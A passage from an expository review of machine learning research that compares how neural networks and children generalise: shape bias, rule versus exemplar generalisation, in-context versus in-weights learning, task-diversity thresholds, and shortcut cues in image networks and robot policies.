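A more serious doubt is whether hidden activity can stand for a choice. Kemp and colleagues raised it about an earlier network study that used a similar method. They argue that things in the same category often have similar internal representations, but that in some well-known cases similarity does not match category membership. Feinman and Lake's networks never had to learn a new name. A more direct test would be to add an output for the new name, train it on one example, and see which of the three candidates it accepts.

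### Comparisons with earlier models

On a poster about the same work, Feinman and Lake list the data that earlier models used: a network by Eliana Colunga and Linda Smith had ten categories with 100 examples each, Kemp and colleagues' model had four with two each, and a network trained on ImageNet had 1,000 with about 1,200 each. The list is not a ranking of the models by efficiency.

In *From the Lexicon to Expectations About Kinds* (2005), Colunga and Smith gave their networks a harder task. Ten categories of solid things were named by shape, and ten categories of nonsolid things were named by material. The networks had to learn both biases and apply each to the right kind of thing, and eight out of ten did. Colunga and Smith fixed the 100 examples in advance, on the assumption that two-and-a-half-year-olds have seen many instances of common categories, rather than trying to find a minimum.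 After 20 passes, with one example of each category per pass, their networks already named new examples about as well as they ever would, and later simulations stopped at 32 passes.

The ImageNet result comes from *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which tested whether a shape bias would appear in a network trained on ordinary photographs, with names that nobody had arranged by shape. The researchers showed the network photographs of an object, a shape match and a colour match. They again counted as its choice the match that produced internal activity more similar to the activity for the object. The network chose the shape match 68% of the time on photographs from a psychology laboratory and 97% of the time on photographs the researchers had found online.

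The 68% can't be compared directly with Feinman and Lake's threshold of 0.7, because Ritter and colleagues' test had two options instead of three. Suppose a network follows shape in a share *s* of the trials and guesses in the rest. With *c* options, its score is *s* + (1 − *s*)/*c*. A score of 0.70 with three options gives *s* = 0.55, and a score of 0.68 with two options gives *s* = 0.36. On this simple measure, the small networks at the threshold had the stronger shape preference, as one might expect after training on names that depended only on shape.

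Ritter and colleagues also trained 15 copies of the network with different seeds. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ImageNet, but their shape bias on the laboratory photographs varied (mean 0.63, standard deviation 0.05) and showed no significant correlation with accuracy. They conclude that otherwise identical networks reach qualitatively different solutions. That may be true, but the test had only 50 items, ten sets of objects on five backgrounds, so one standard deviation is only two or three items. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT, which differed far more on swapped sentences, are much better evidence for the same conclusion.

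### Shape bias and vocabulary growth

Toddlers typically learn new words slowly at first and then much faster. In *Shape and the first hundred nouns* (2004), Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith tested eight children every three weeks, starting when they knew fewer than 25 nouns. The children learned nouns faster as they began to pay more attention to shape. Feinman and Lake cite correlations from this study of 0.75 on average across a single child's sessions and 0.81 between children.

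Feinman and Lake looked for the same pattern in networks by training 20 copies of their picture network on a more realistic vocabulary of 36 names based on shape, 12 colour words and 12 texture words. They counted a shape name as learned once the network got it right for at least 80% of its training pictures, and divided the first 30 passes through the data into ten "sessions". The correlation between shape choices and newly learned names averaged 0.53 across the sessions of a single network and was 0.76 between networks.

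The correlations are similar in networks and children, but neither set shows that the shape bias speeds up word learning. A network that happens to become good at extracting shapes early will do well both at learning shape names and at the shape test, even if neither causes the other. The evidence for toddlers is better because Smith and colleagues randomly assigned children to training, and the trained group then learned more object names at home. A similar experiment could teach one group of networks a shape bias first, then test whether it learns new names faster than a group without that training. Feinman and Lake suggest trying this with large image models.

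### Sentences instead of objects

A recent experiment with text appears to contradict these results. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) trained small Transformers on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which the three invented adjectives stand for shape, colour and texture. Every blicket was "mundi", while the other two words varied. The training data had 32 categories with 12 to 16 examples each, far more than Feinman and Lake's networks needed. With familiar nouns, the models always preferred the right shape word to a wrong one, but with new nouns they did so only 50% to 52% of the time (guessing gives 50%).

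But the main test gave the models no example of the new category, whereas the toddlers always saw one teema before they had to find another. Knowing that all teemas have the same shape doesn't tell you what that shape is if you have never seen one, so even a learner with a perfect shape bias would score 50%.

In a follow-up closer to the toddlers' test, Cacioli put one sentence describing a new noun before the question, and the average rank of the correct shape word improved from 5.65 to 4.28. But it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models apparently ranked words higher if they had just appeared, without connecting them to the noun. This was partly because the models had never been trained on the new nouns and represented them all almost identically. The sentences also followed only a few templates, and the variety of the training data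 can affect whether a Transformer learns a general rule. The models' failure therefore does not show that models trained on text cannot acquire second-order generalisation.

Examples in a prompt may change how a pretrained model generalises, without further training. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) gave a model three examples of a new category. The model tended to generalise more by shape when the examples varied in colour than when they varied in shape, though the paper calls this only a hint of the expected pattern.

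### Children and networks with few labels

Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, gave children and networks the same pictures and varied the number of labels. Twenty-four children aged five to seven each learned six invented categories, defined by size, shape or surface pattern. For each category, they saw six pairs of objects, each for six seconds, and the experimenter named the category for one, three or all six pairs. The children then picked out members of the category from 12 new pictures. Qiu and Leong trained a standard 18-layer convolutional network on the same pairs, with 20 random seeds. They also varied how well the objects in each pair lined up, so that the defining property was easy to spot in some pairs but obscured by different properties in others.

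These are the shares of correct answers for size and shape when the property was easy to spot:

| Category defined by | Learner | 1 label | 3 labels | 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Children | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Shape | Network | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Size | Children | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Size | Network | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The children found shape easy with a single label, while the network was barely above chance (0.5) and improved as labels were added. The network did better than the children on size at first. When other properties obscured the defining one, extra labels no longer helped the network with shape, and it scored between 0.53 and 0.60. The children still scored at least 0.79 on shape in these conditions. They did poorly on size, which the network got right every time. Averaged over all conditions, extra labels did not reliably help the children.

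The children had spent years learning names before the experiment, so the comparison cannot show whether their advantage with shape came from the kind of experience that Smith and colleagues gave their toddlers or from a bias they were born with. The children and the network also received slightly different information. When a pair had no label, the children heard only "Look at these!", whereas the network received information about whether the two objects belonged to the same category, and it went through its training data 200 times. The children's scores are also imprecise, because 24 children learned six categories each and the results were spread over 18 conditions, an average of eight per condition. The reversal between shape and size is still large enough to take seriously, but small differences between the children's scores are not.

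## When does a network learn a general rule instead of relying on remembered examples?

A network is more likely to learn a general rule when its training data cover many different tasks or categories, because storing a separate answer for each one becomes harder. In controlled experiments, networks have switched from stored answers to a general rule at anywhere from about a hundred to tens of thousands of training tasks, depending on the size of the network and the length of training. More variety does not always help, because new examples that tie a cue more closely to an answer can create a shortcut.

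### Two ways to classify a green circle

Suppose you have learned that green diamonds are "daxes", while purple diamonds and purple circles are "feps". Is a green circle a dax or a fep? In rule-based generalisation, you use the fewest cues that explain the labels. Colour alone explains them, so the green circle is a dax. In exemplar-based generalisation, you compare the new object with remembered examples on every cue. The green circle matches the green diamonds in colour and the purple circles in shape, so "dax" and "fep" are equally good answers.

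People typically say "dax" here, although psychologists have found both kinds of generalisation in people. Neither kind is always better. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a rule carries over to new combinations of cues but may generalise too far when the data contain many rare cases.

A network that answers "fep" may not be comparing examples at all. It may simply find shape easier to use than colour. To separate these explanations, Dasgupta and colleagues use three training sets and always test on green circles, which none of the sets contains:

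| Training condition | Daxes | Feps | Answer by rule | Answer by exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamonds | Purple circles | Depends on the preferred cue | Depends on the preferred cue |
| Zero shot | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds and purple circles | Dax | Either |

The cue-conflict condition, described earlier, provides no evidence about which cue matters, so it measures which one the network prefers. The zero-shot condition leaves all circles out of training to test whether the network has learned to use colour and can still do so when the shape is new.

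The partial-exposure condition adds purple circles to the training data. A network that follows colour already labels these correctly, so adding them should not change its predictions, but they can lead a network that compares examples to call a green circle a fep. Exemplar bias is therefore measured as the accuracy after zero-shot training minus the accuracy after partial exposure. It is 0 for a pure rule learner. For a pure exemplar learner with no preference between the cues, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, so the bias is 0.5.

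### Points, film reviews and faces

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the method on points in a plane, where the horizontal position decided the label and the vertical position was a distraction. The two directions were interchangeable, so neither was easier to learn. A linear classifier, which separates the classes with a straight line, showed no exemplar bias. A Gaussian process, which labels a point by its similarity to training points, showed a large one. Both results match how these methods are designed to work, which supports the measure. A neural network with two hidden units fell in between, and wider networks had more exemplar bias.

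The next experiment used film reviews. The correct label was the review's sentiment, positive or negative, and the distracting cue was the word "film", which appears in about half of the reviews of each kind. The network was a small LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. Its accuracy on the withheld combination was 19.7% after cue-conflict training, so the word was much easier for it to use than the sentiment. After training only on reviews without "film", it scored 84% on reviews with it. When the training set also contained reviews with "film", all of the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell to 30.1%.

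That fall gives an exemplar bias of 0.54, but some of it must come from the network's tendency to rely on the word, because comparing examples on two equally easy cues would lower accuracy to 50%, not 30%. Dasgupta and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using photographs of faces, where they could test six pairs of cues, such as sex and hair colour, some of them about equally easy to learn. The exemplar bias was larger when the distracting cue was easier, but it remained above zero after they accounted for this. The network's depth and width made no difference.

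Adding correctly labelled photographs could therefore make a network less accurate on blond men, who are rare in this collection. When Dasgupta and colleagues trained one small network to tell men from women, it classified 60% of blond men correctly if the training set included blond women and 75% if it did not. When the task was to recognise blond hair, leaving out men with other hair colours raised accuracy on blond men from 50% to 68%.

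Partial exposure also creates a correlation between the distracting cue and the label. The loss of accuracy nearly disappeared with the other training sets that had the same correlation, but those sets included some examples of the combination used in the test, which would raise accuracy in any case. A network that simply adds up the evidence from both cues would also show exemplar bias, so the bias does not prove that a network stores individual examples.

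### Learning from the prompt or from the weights

A transformer can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning, or it can store the answers in its weights during training, which is called in-weights learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) examined which properties of the training data lead to one or the other.

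The experiment used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence contained eight labeled characters, followed by one for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the final character had already appeared three times among the eight, so the network could either copy its label from the prompt or recall it from the weights. A second character also appeared three times, to prevent the network from just copying the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were random, so the prompt seldom contained the answer and the network usually had to recall it.

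Two tests separate the strategies. In the in-context test, the network is given four drawings of each of two new characters, randomly labeled 0 and 1, and must label another drawing of one of them. Guessing between the two labels is right 50% of the time. In the in-weights test, the network must label a familiar character that does not appear in the prompt, so it cannot copy the label from there. Guessing among the 1,600 possible labels is almost always wrong.

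Increasing the share of bursty sequences strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. With the share fixed at 90%, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did a further increase to 12,800, which Chan and colleagues made by rotating and flipping the drawings. A network can use one copying procedure for any number of characters, but it has to store each label separately. Each character also appears less often in a larger set, but this does not fully explain the result, because networks with 1,600 characters were much slower to store the labels even after the same number of exposures per character.

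Giving each character several possible labels, but using only one within a sequence, also strengthened in-context learning. Using varied drawings of a character instead of a single image had the same effect. The variation made characters harder to recognise, but it interfered more with storing labels than with copying them.

In these experiments, no network stayed good at both kinds of learning. Chan and colleagues found a way to get both by making some characters much more common than others. They set the frequency of the character at rank *x* in proportion to

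1 / *x*^α

When α = 0, all characters are equally common. When α = 1, the most common character appears ten times as often as the tenth, and with 12,800 characters the top ten account for about 29% of all appearances. When α = 3, the top three account for 97%.

At α = 0, the networks learned only from the prompt. At α = 1, they stored the labels of the ten most common characters and still learned new characters from the prompt. At higher values, they lost the ability to learn from the prompt. They did not memorise the rare characters at any value of α. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula with α close to 1, which may help explain why language models can both store information and learn from the prompt. But Chan and colleagues warn that the best value of α may depend on how the network is trained.

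The network's design also mattered. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, never did better than guessing on the in-context test, even though Chan and colleagues matched their depth and number of weights to the transformers'.

### Rules from the weights, examples from the prompt

A network can learn from a prompt by comparing examples one by one, but it could also work out a rule from them. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested this with partial exposure, using lists of numbers as objects and each half of a list as one cue. They gave some transformers the labelled objects during training and others only in the prompt.

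The transformers followed the rule completely when the information was in their weights, but when it was in the prompt, they chose the two labels that partly matched the new object equally often. They did not choose a third label that was also in the prompt, which shows that they were not guessing at random. The transformers that used the prompt had been trained on sequences that could be solved by either rules or comparisons, so their training favoured neither strategy. A transformer trained on sequences that only a rule could solve also applied rules to information in the prompt.

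A language model with 70 billion weights, by contrast, was partly rule-based when it learned from a prompt. The prompts used colour and shape words as cues and nonsense words as labels. When one cue predicted the labels better, the model followed that cue more often than it did in a control prompt where neither cue was more predictive. A model with 7 billion weights did so less, and one with 1 billion compared examples almost exclusively. Making the transformers trained on lists of numbers larger had no such effect. The researchers suggest that models learn rule-like generalisation from language itself, but only if they are large. The transformer that used rules in the prompt after rule-based training supports this idea, but it was trained on lists of numbers, not language.

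Neural networks also don't always follow rules when they learn in their weights. The networks that Dasgupta and colleagues trained on reviews and faces learned this way, yet they showed exemplar bias. Those networks had different designs and learned from much messier cues.

### How many tasks are enough?

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can solve tasks it has never seen. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The prompt gave up to 16 examples, each an input **x** and an output *y* = **w** · **x** plus random noise, and the network had to predict the next output. The researchers varied the number of different lists **w** used in training from a few to about a million (2²⁰).

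A network can solve this in two ways. The memorising method checks how well each training task fits the examples in the prompt and averages the tasks, giving far more weight to those that fit well. The general method, ridge regression, estimates **w** directly from the examples:

**w** = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**

Here X holds the inputs, **y** the outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix.

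To illustrate the difference with a single number *w*, suppose the training tasks were *w* = 1 and *w* = 3, the new task is *w* = 5, and σ² = 0.25. From the example *x* = 1, *y* = 5, the memorising method gives 3, the closer training task, and more examples only increase its confidence in that answer. Ridge regression gives 5/(1 + 0.25) = 4 and approaches 5 as examples are added.

The memorising method is the best possible on the training tasks, so a perfectly trained network would always adopt it. The transformers adopted it when trained on up to about 64 tasks. When trained on more, they moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks, although their training loss was slightly higher than the memorising method's.

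Raventós and colleagues placed the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, because the effect of further training reversed there. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, training the network on more sequences from the same tasks made it behave more like the memorising method. Above the threshold, further training of this kind made it behave more like ridge regression. This is surprising because at 32,768 tasks the network had already been trained on each task about 3,900 times, and one would expect more repetition to make it more specialised.

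In a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from about 16,000 tasks at 8 dimensions to about 66,000 at 32. Stronger weight decay lowered it but also made the predictions worse. Feinman and Lake's networks acquired a shape bias from a handful of categories, so 16,000 is not a general requirement for learning something abstract.

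### Later work on the threshold

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) found the same change from memorising to generalising in regression, classification, and predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn. But the number of tasks at which this change happened depended on how long the network trained. With a moderate number of tasks, a network generalised at first and later switched to memorising.

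They explain the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. A network's preference for memorising is

η = γ *N*^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

where *N* is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much the memorising method reduces the training loss compared with the general method. ΔC is the extra complexity of the memorising method, which has to store every task. The constants γ and α, and a third constant inside ΔC, come from fitting the formula to the networks' behaviour. (This α is unrelated to the one for character frequencies.) The network generalises when η is negative and memorises when it is positive.

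Early in training, *N* is small and the simpler, general method dominates. The first term then grows, and memorising eventually takes over. Adding tasks raises ΔC and delays the switch more than proportionally. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio of ΔC to ΔL would quadruple the number of steps before the switch. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each method and measured the size of the smallest file. The formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, including for combinations of task number and training time not used to fit it. Wider networks memorised more, as if their penalty for complexity were smaller.

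The urn results conflict with those of Raventós and colleagues on one point. Urn networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising, whereas the regression networks above the threshold kept moving towards the general method, even when small ones were trained for two million steps.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found two thresholds that may explain the disagreement. They trained small transformers on sequences of ten symbols, in which the current symbol sets the probabilities for the next one. Each task was a different table of these probabilities. A network can predict the next symbol by recognising which table produced the sequence and recalling that table, or by counting which symbols have followed the current one so far in the sequence. Counting also works for tables that were not in the training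 data.

With fewer than about 94 tables, the networks memorised from the start. Between 94 and about 7,000, they learned to count first and switched to memorising later. With more than 7,000, they apparently never switch. In an experiment of fixed length, researchers can easily confuse the number of tasks a network needs to generalise at first with the number it needs to generalise permanently.

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns to count relative to how quickly it memorises. When Gibson and colleagues made the network learn the counting method more slowly without changing its design, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving part of the network the identity of the table in use, the threshold rose tenfold. At 94 tables, 64 networks that differed only in their random seeds split into those that learned to count early and those that still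 had not after 50,000 updates.

The upper threshold seems to reflect how many tables the network can store. The threshold is an extrapolation, because nobody can train a network forever to check that it never switches to memorising. Gibson and colleagues found that the time before memorising grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − *K*)², where *K* is the number of tables. By that formula, the delay is 25 times as long at 6,300 tables as at 3,500. Reddy is an author of both this paper and the one by Wurgaft and colleagues, so the two explanations are not entirely independent, although they rest on different experiments.

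The variety of training tasks depends on how much they differ as well as how many there are, so a thousand very similar tasks may teach a network less than a hundred different ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the tasks were spread. They treated each regression task as a direction in space and took the training tasks from a region around one pole of a sphere. Transformers solved tasks near the opposite pole only when this region extended at least about 120 degrees from the first pole. This angle stayed about the same whatever the number of dimensions, unlike the number of tasks needed in the earlier experiment. In three dimensions, such a region covers three quarters of the sphere, so the networks had to train on a broad sample of tasks before they generalised to the rest.

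*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that, in its regression setting, the network switches from memorising to generalising at the same level of task diversity whichever tasks are used for testing. This fits the idea that the threshold depends on what the network learned, not on the choice of test.

More training examples of a single rule can also make a network slower to generalise. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), a network predicted grids of values that followed a fixed rule. Beyond a certain number of training examples, it needed more updates to generalise. The researchers also gave each example a short random ending, which the network could only memorise. With larger training sets, it learned the grids before the much shorter endings, so the shared rule did make the grids easier to fit. They suggest that the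 growing burden of fitting individual examples cancels out this benefit.

### Robots that follow the camera angle

Varied data can still contain shortcuts if it combines collections that each have little variety. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. Robot policies are networks that turn camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Many of them learn from Open X-Embodiment, which combines more than a million recordings from separate datasets, each of which tends to cover only a few rooms and camera positions. Of about 182,000 tasks in the 27 datasets Xing and colleagues examined, only 165 occurred in more than one.

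A policy can then use the scene, rather than the instruction, to determine the task. In one test, a robot had learned one instruction with the camera in position A and another with the camera in position B. When it received the second instruction with the camera in position A, it carried out the first.

Xing and colleagues calculate how closely the camera position is tied to the task when there are two equally large datasets with no tasks or positions in common. They assume that the task and position vary independently within each dataset. On a scale where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that each completely determines the other, the link is

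4 / (*H* + 4)

where *H* is the variety of tasks and camera positions within the datasets, measured in bits and added together. With one task and one position per dataset, *H* = 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four positions in each, every one of these sets contributes 2 bits, so *H* = 8 and the link falls to 1/3. It weakens further when the datasets share tasks or positions, and disappears when they overlap completely.

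In simulation, Xing and colleagues trained three kinds of policy on pairs of datasets and tested them with the camera positions swapped. They varied the range of camera positions within each dataset, the distance between the two ranges, and the number of object locations, from one to five per dataset. More variety within the datasets and smaller gaps between them generally reduced reliance on the shortcut, and success on the swapped test rose from zero. However, the policy that received no written instructions did not benefit from more object locations.

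More varied data helped only if the variation was independent of the task. Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each of ten tasks its own position, so the position identified the exact task. Success on the swapped test dropped to zero.

They then tried to repair the problem on a real robot. They added recordings of a third object, filmed from both camera positions, to connect the two original datasets. In another version, they used software to generate images of each scene from the other position. Human judges scored how far the robot followed the camera position instead of the instruction:

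| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with camera positions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original two datasets | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both positions | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views from the other position | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object removed the shortcut even though the first two were still filmed from only one position each. If the recordings of the third object made up half of each dataset, the link between task and camera position would fall only from 1 to 0.4. A network may therefore not need perfectly balanced data to stop relying on a shortcut.

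Partial exposure had the opposite effect on the networks that Dasgupta and colleagues studied, even though the added examples also fit the intended rule. The effects differed because all the purple circles were feps, which encouraged the network to associate circles with that label. The robot saw the third object from both camera positions with the same instruction, so camera position did not predict what to do with that object.

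## Which cue does a network use when several predict the answer?

When several cues predict the answer equally well, a network usually relies on the one that is easiest to extract from the input, and it may learn little about the others. In experiments with simple pictures, the easiest cue has usually been colour. A network may even rely on an easy cue when a harder one is right more often, but it relies less on the easy cue the more often that cue is wrong in the training examples.

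### Four cues that are always right

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which every cue predicted the label perfectly. The images showed simple objects from three classes on a black background. Each class had its own shape, size, colour and range of orientations. These four cues could be combined in 3⁴ = 81 ways, but the training set contained only the three combinations in which all four cues belonged to the same class.

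The test pictures covered all 81 combinations. A picture might have the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, so the network's answer would show which cue it was following. Scimeca and colleagues scored the answers four times, using a different cue as the correct label each time. A network that uses only colour scores 100% when the labels follow colour and 33% when they follow shape, because colour and shape belong to the same class in a third of the combinations.

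A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer (a transformer for images), each trained from ten different sets of starting weights, all followed colour almost all the time. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33% for the other cues, which is what they would score if they had learned nothing about them. The convolutional network also learned something about size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label, size became the dominant cue.

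In photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. These preferences were weaker, and the three cues together could not explain the networks' perfect accuracy on matched pictures. The networks must have used something else that nobody had labelled, which the method could not rank because it only ranks the cues that researchers include.

Networks already trained on other data can have a different order of preference. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* tested GPT-4o and versions of Gemini and Claude with prompts in which colour and shape conflicted, as in Dasgupta and colleagues' green circle. On average the models favoured shape. When the prompt described the objects in words, they tended to favour whichever property it mentioned first. The preference for colour found in networks trained from scratch on pictures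 like Scimeca and colleagues' therefore does not apply to all networks.

### How common are the solutions that use each cue?

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the training data almost perfectly, some by using colour and others by using orientation. Scimeca and colleagues compared these two kinds of solution. Ordinary training almost never produces an orientation solution, so they made one by training a network on all the combinations, labelled by orientation. This network also fits the original training set, which contains only three of the combinations.

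They first changed the weights slightly in random directions. The loss rose slowly around the colour solution and steeply around the orientation solution, so the colour solution lies in a flatter region. Next they moved the weights a random distance away from each solution and trained the network again. Networks moved away from the colour solution returned to using colour even from the largest distances tested. Those moved away from the other solutions increasingly switched to colour as the distance grew. Finally, they found a path of weights between the colour and orientation solutions that kept the training loss close to zero. Networks along most of this path used colour and switched to orientation only near the orientation end.

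All three results suggest that colour solutions are more common among the possible weights. The evidence is indirect, because each test examines only the weights near a few solutions, and it does not always match the networks' preferences. For example, the convolutional network preferred size to shape, but the region that led back to shape was larger than the one that led back to size. In the face experiment, the networks preferred gender to age, but the loss rose more steeply around the gender solution.

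Scimeca and colleagues also looked for the smallest version of the convolutional network that could learn each cue. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 weights could not fully learn orientation. Networks prefer the cues in this same order, which is one reason several theories of shortcut learning start from the simplicity of the cues.

### What happens to the unused cue?

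A network that answers by colour may still hold information about shape. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for such information by training small classifiers, called probes, on a network's internal activity while keeping the network's weights fixed. If a probe can identify an object's shape from this activity, the network still holds that information.

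In one study, researchers used pictures that varied in shape, texture and colour. They first probed untrained convolutional networks and found that colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. In one of these networks, a probe could read colour perfectly. They then trained networks to name one property while the other two varied independently. Training made the named property easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable. It made the other two harder to read, though probes could still read them better than chance.

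Hermann and Lampinen next trained networks on data in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. A network could have strengthened both, but one always ended up much easier to read from its layers than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In some layers, the less readable property was even harder to read than before training, although it would have given the right answer every time. They suggest probing an untrained network to predict, with little compute, which cues it will use.

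Another experiment paired a partly reliable cue with one that was always right. Training suppressed the partly reliable cue by about the same amount at most rates of agreement between the two cues, including rates as low as 10%. The partly reliable cue became slightly easier to read than before training only when the cues agreed 90% of the time.

Probes show what information is present, but they do not measure how much accuracy falls when it is lost. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured this by combining layers trained on different data. They trained one network on pictures with a shortcut and another on clean pictures, which had no shortcut. They then joined the early layers of the shortcut network to later layers trained on clean pictures. If this combined network made more errors than the clean one, the early layers were not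 passing on useful information.

Tsoy and Konstantinov tried this with four network designs and three image datasets, including one in which a digit in the corner revealed the label. No single group of layers caused the whole loss of accuracy. The early layers mainly made the shortcut easier for later layers to use, while information about the intended cue disappeared mainly in the later layers. The details varied so much between designs and datasets that the researchers doubt one repair method would suit them all.

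A network can use a cue that leaves only a weak trace in its internal activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output two facts about a string of ones and zeros. The easy fact was the value of a single digit, and the hard fact was whether the sum of four other digits was odd or even. The networks learned to output both perfectly on new strings. But the easy fact accounted for much more of the variation in their internal activity, and the gap narrowed when the networks learned the hard fact first. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed almost no sign of the hard fact, so someone relying on it could have concluded that the networks had not learned that fact.

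### An easy cue against a more reliable one

Hermann and Lampinen also made an easy cue compete with a harder but often more reliable one. Their inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. A network could compute the easy cue from a weighted sum of the digits in the first half. The hard cue depended on how digits in the second half combined, so no weighted sum could extract it. The hard cue was right 90% of the time, and they varied the easy cue's accuracy from 50% to 100%. To measure how much a network relied on each cue, they tested it on strings in which the other cue was random.

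The networks already relied on the easy cue more than on the hard cue when the easy cue was right 80% of the time. Probes could read the hard cue reliably only in networks that were using it. When the second half was uninformative, probes could still read individual digits from it with about 80% accuracy, so the networks had kept much of the raw information but had not learned to combine it.

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, found a similar preference in small black-and-white pictures. The easy cue was how dots were spread across the picture, for example towards the centre or the corners. The hard cue was a combination of three symbols, such as two crosses and a plus sign. Both cues used the same number of pixels. After training on pictures in which both cues were always right, a network with one hidden layer scored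 96% on the dots alone and 33%, chance level for three classes, on the symbols alone. The network could learn the symbols perfectly when they were the only cue, but it needed about nine times as many passes through the data as it did for the dots.

Wolnitza and Dellen then made the dots wrong in 23% of the pictures, while the symbols stayed perfectly reliable. These are the average scores over five runs for networks with 100 units in each hidden layer:

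| Hidden layers | Dots alone | Symbols alone | Both cues, as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 85% | 87% |
| 2 | 68% | 84% | 86% |
| 3 | 67% | 82% | 83% |
| 10 | 93% | 33% | 74% |

The networks with up to three hidden layers learned both cues. Those with ten kept relying on the dots, even though this limited their accuracy to about 77% on pictures like those in training. Their training may have ended too soon, because it stopped automatically when progress stalled and the symbols took hundreds of passes to learn. Ten-layer networks with 10 or 500 units per layer averaged about 40% accuracy on the symbols, with wide margins of error, as one would expect if about one run in five had learned them.

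### Separating predictivity from availability

The dots and the symbols differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell what made the dots easier. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) designed data in which they could set each cue's predictivity and availability independently. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the correct answer, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input.

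Each example starts as two numbers, *z*_s for the shortcut cue and *z*_c for the intended cue, which they call the core cue. The sign of each number, positive or negative, points to one of two classes, and the cue's predictivity is the probability that it points to the right one. Hermann and colleagues then turn the two numbers into an input **x** of 100 numbers:

**x** = α_s *z*_s **w**_s + α_c *z*_c **w**_c

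Here **w**_s and **w**_c are fixed random directions, and α_s and α_c set the size of each cue in the input. Making α_s 64 times as large as α_c does not change the information either cue gives about the label, so the best possible classifier would give the same answers. A network that relies more on the shortcut when α_s is larger must be responding to the shortcut's availability.

Some use of a less reliable cue is reasonable when both cues carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare the network with the best possible classifier:

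bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

Reliance on the shortcut cue is measured with 900 test points that cover all combinations of the two cues evenly. If *a*_s is the share of answers that agree with the shortcut cue and *a*_c the share that agree with the core cue, and neither is below one half, then reliance equals 2(*a*_s − *a*_c). It is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut cue and −1 for one that uses only the core cue.

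A network with a positive bias uses the shortcut more than the best classifier does, but it may still use the core cue more than the shortcut. Suppose the core cue is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%. With the settings in these experiments, the best classifier gives the core cue about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut and has a reliance of about −0.67. A network with a bias of 0.53, a value from one of the paper's examples, would have a reliance of −0.14 and still agree with the core cue slightly more often.

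When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they were biased towards it even if it was less predictive. Linear networks showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of standard nonlinear units produced a bias. It grew with the number of layers, which fits Wolnitza and Dellen's results for ten-layer networks. The paper's mathematical analysis shows the same contrast between linear and nonlinear networks, though it depends on several approximations.

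Hermann and colleagues then represented the two cues as the colours of a circle and a square in images. The circle was the shortcut, and they controlled its availability by changing its size. A standard image network became more biased towards the circle as the circle's area increased to five times the original. At four times the original area, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was less reliable than the square's.

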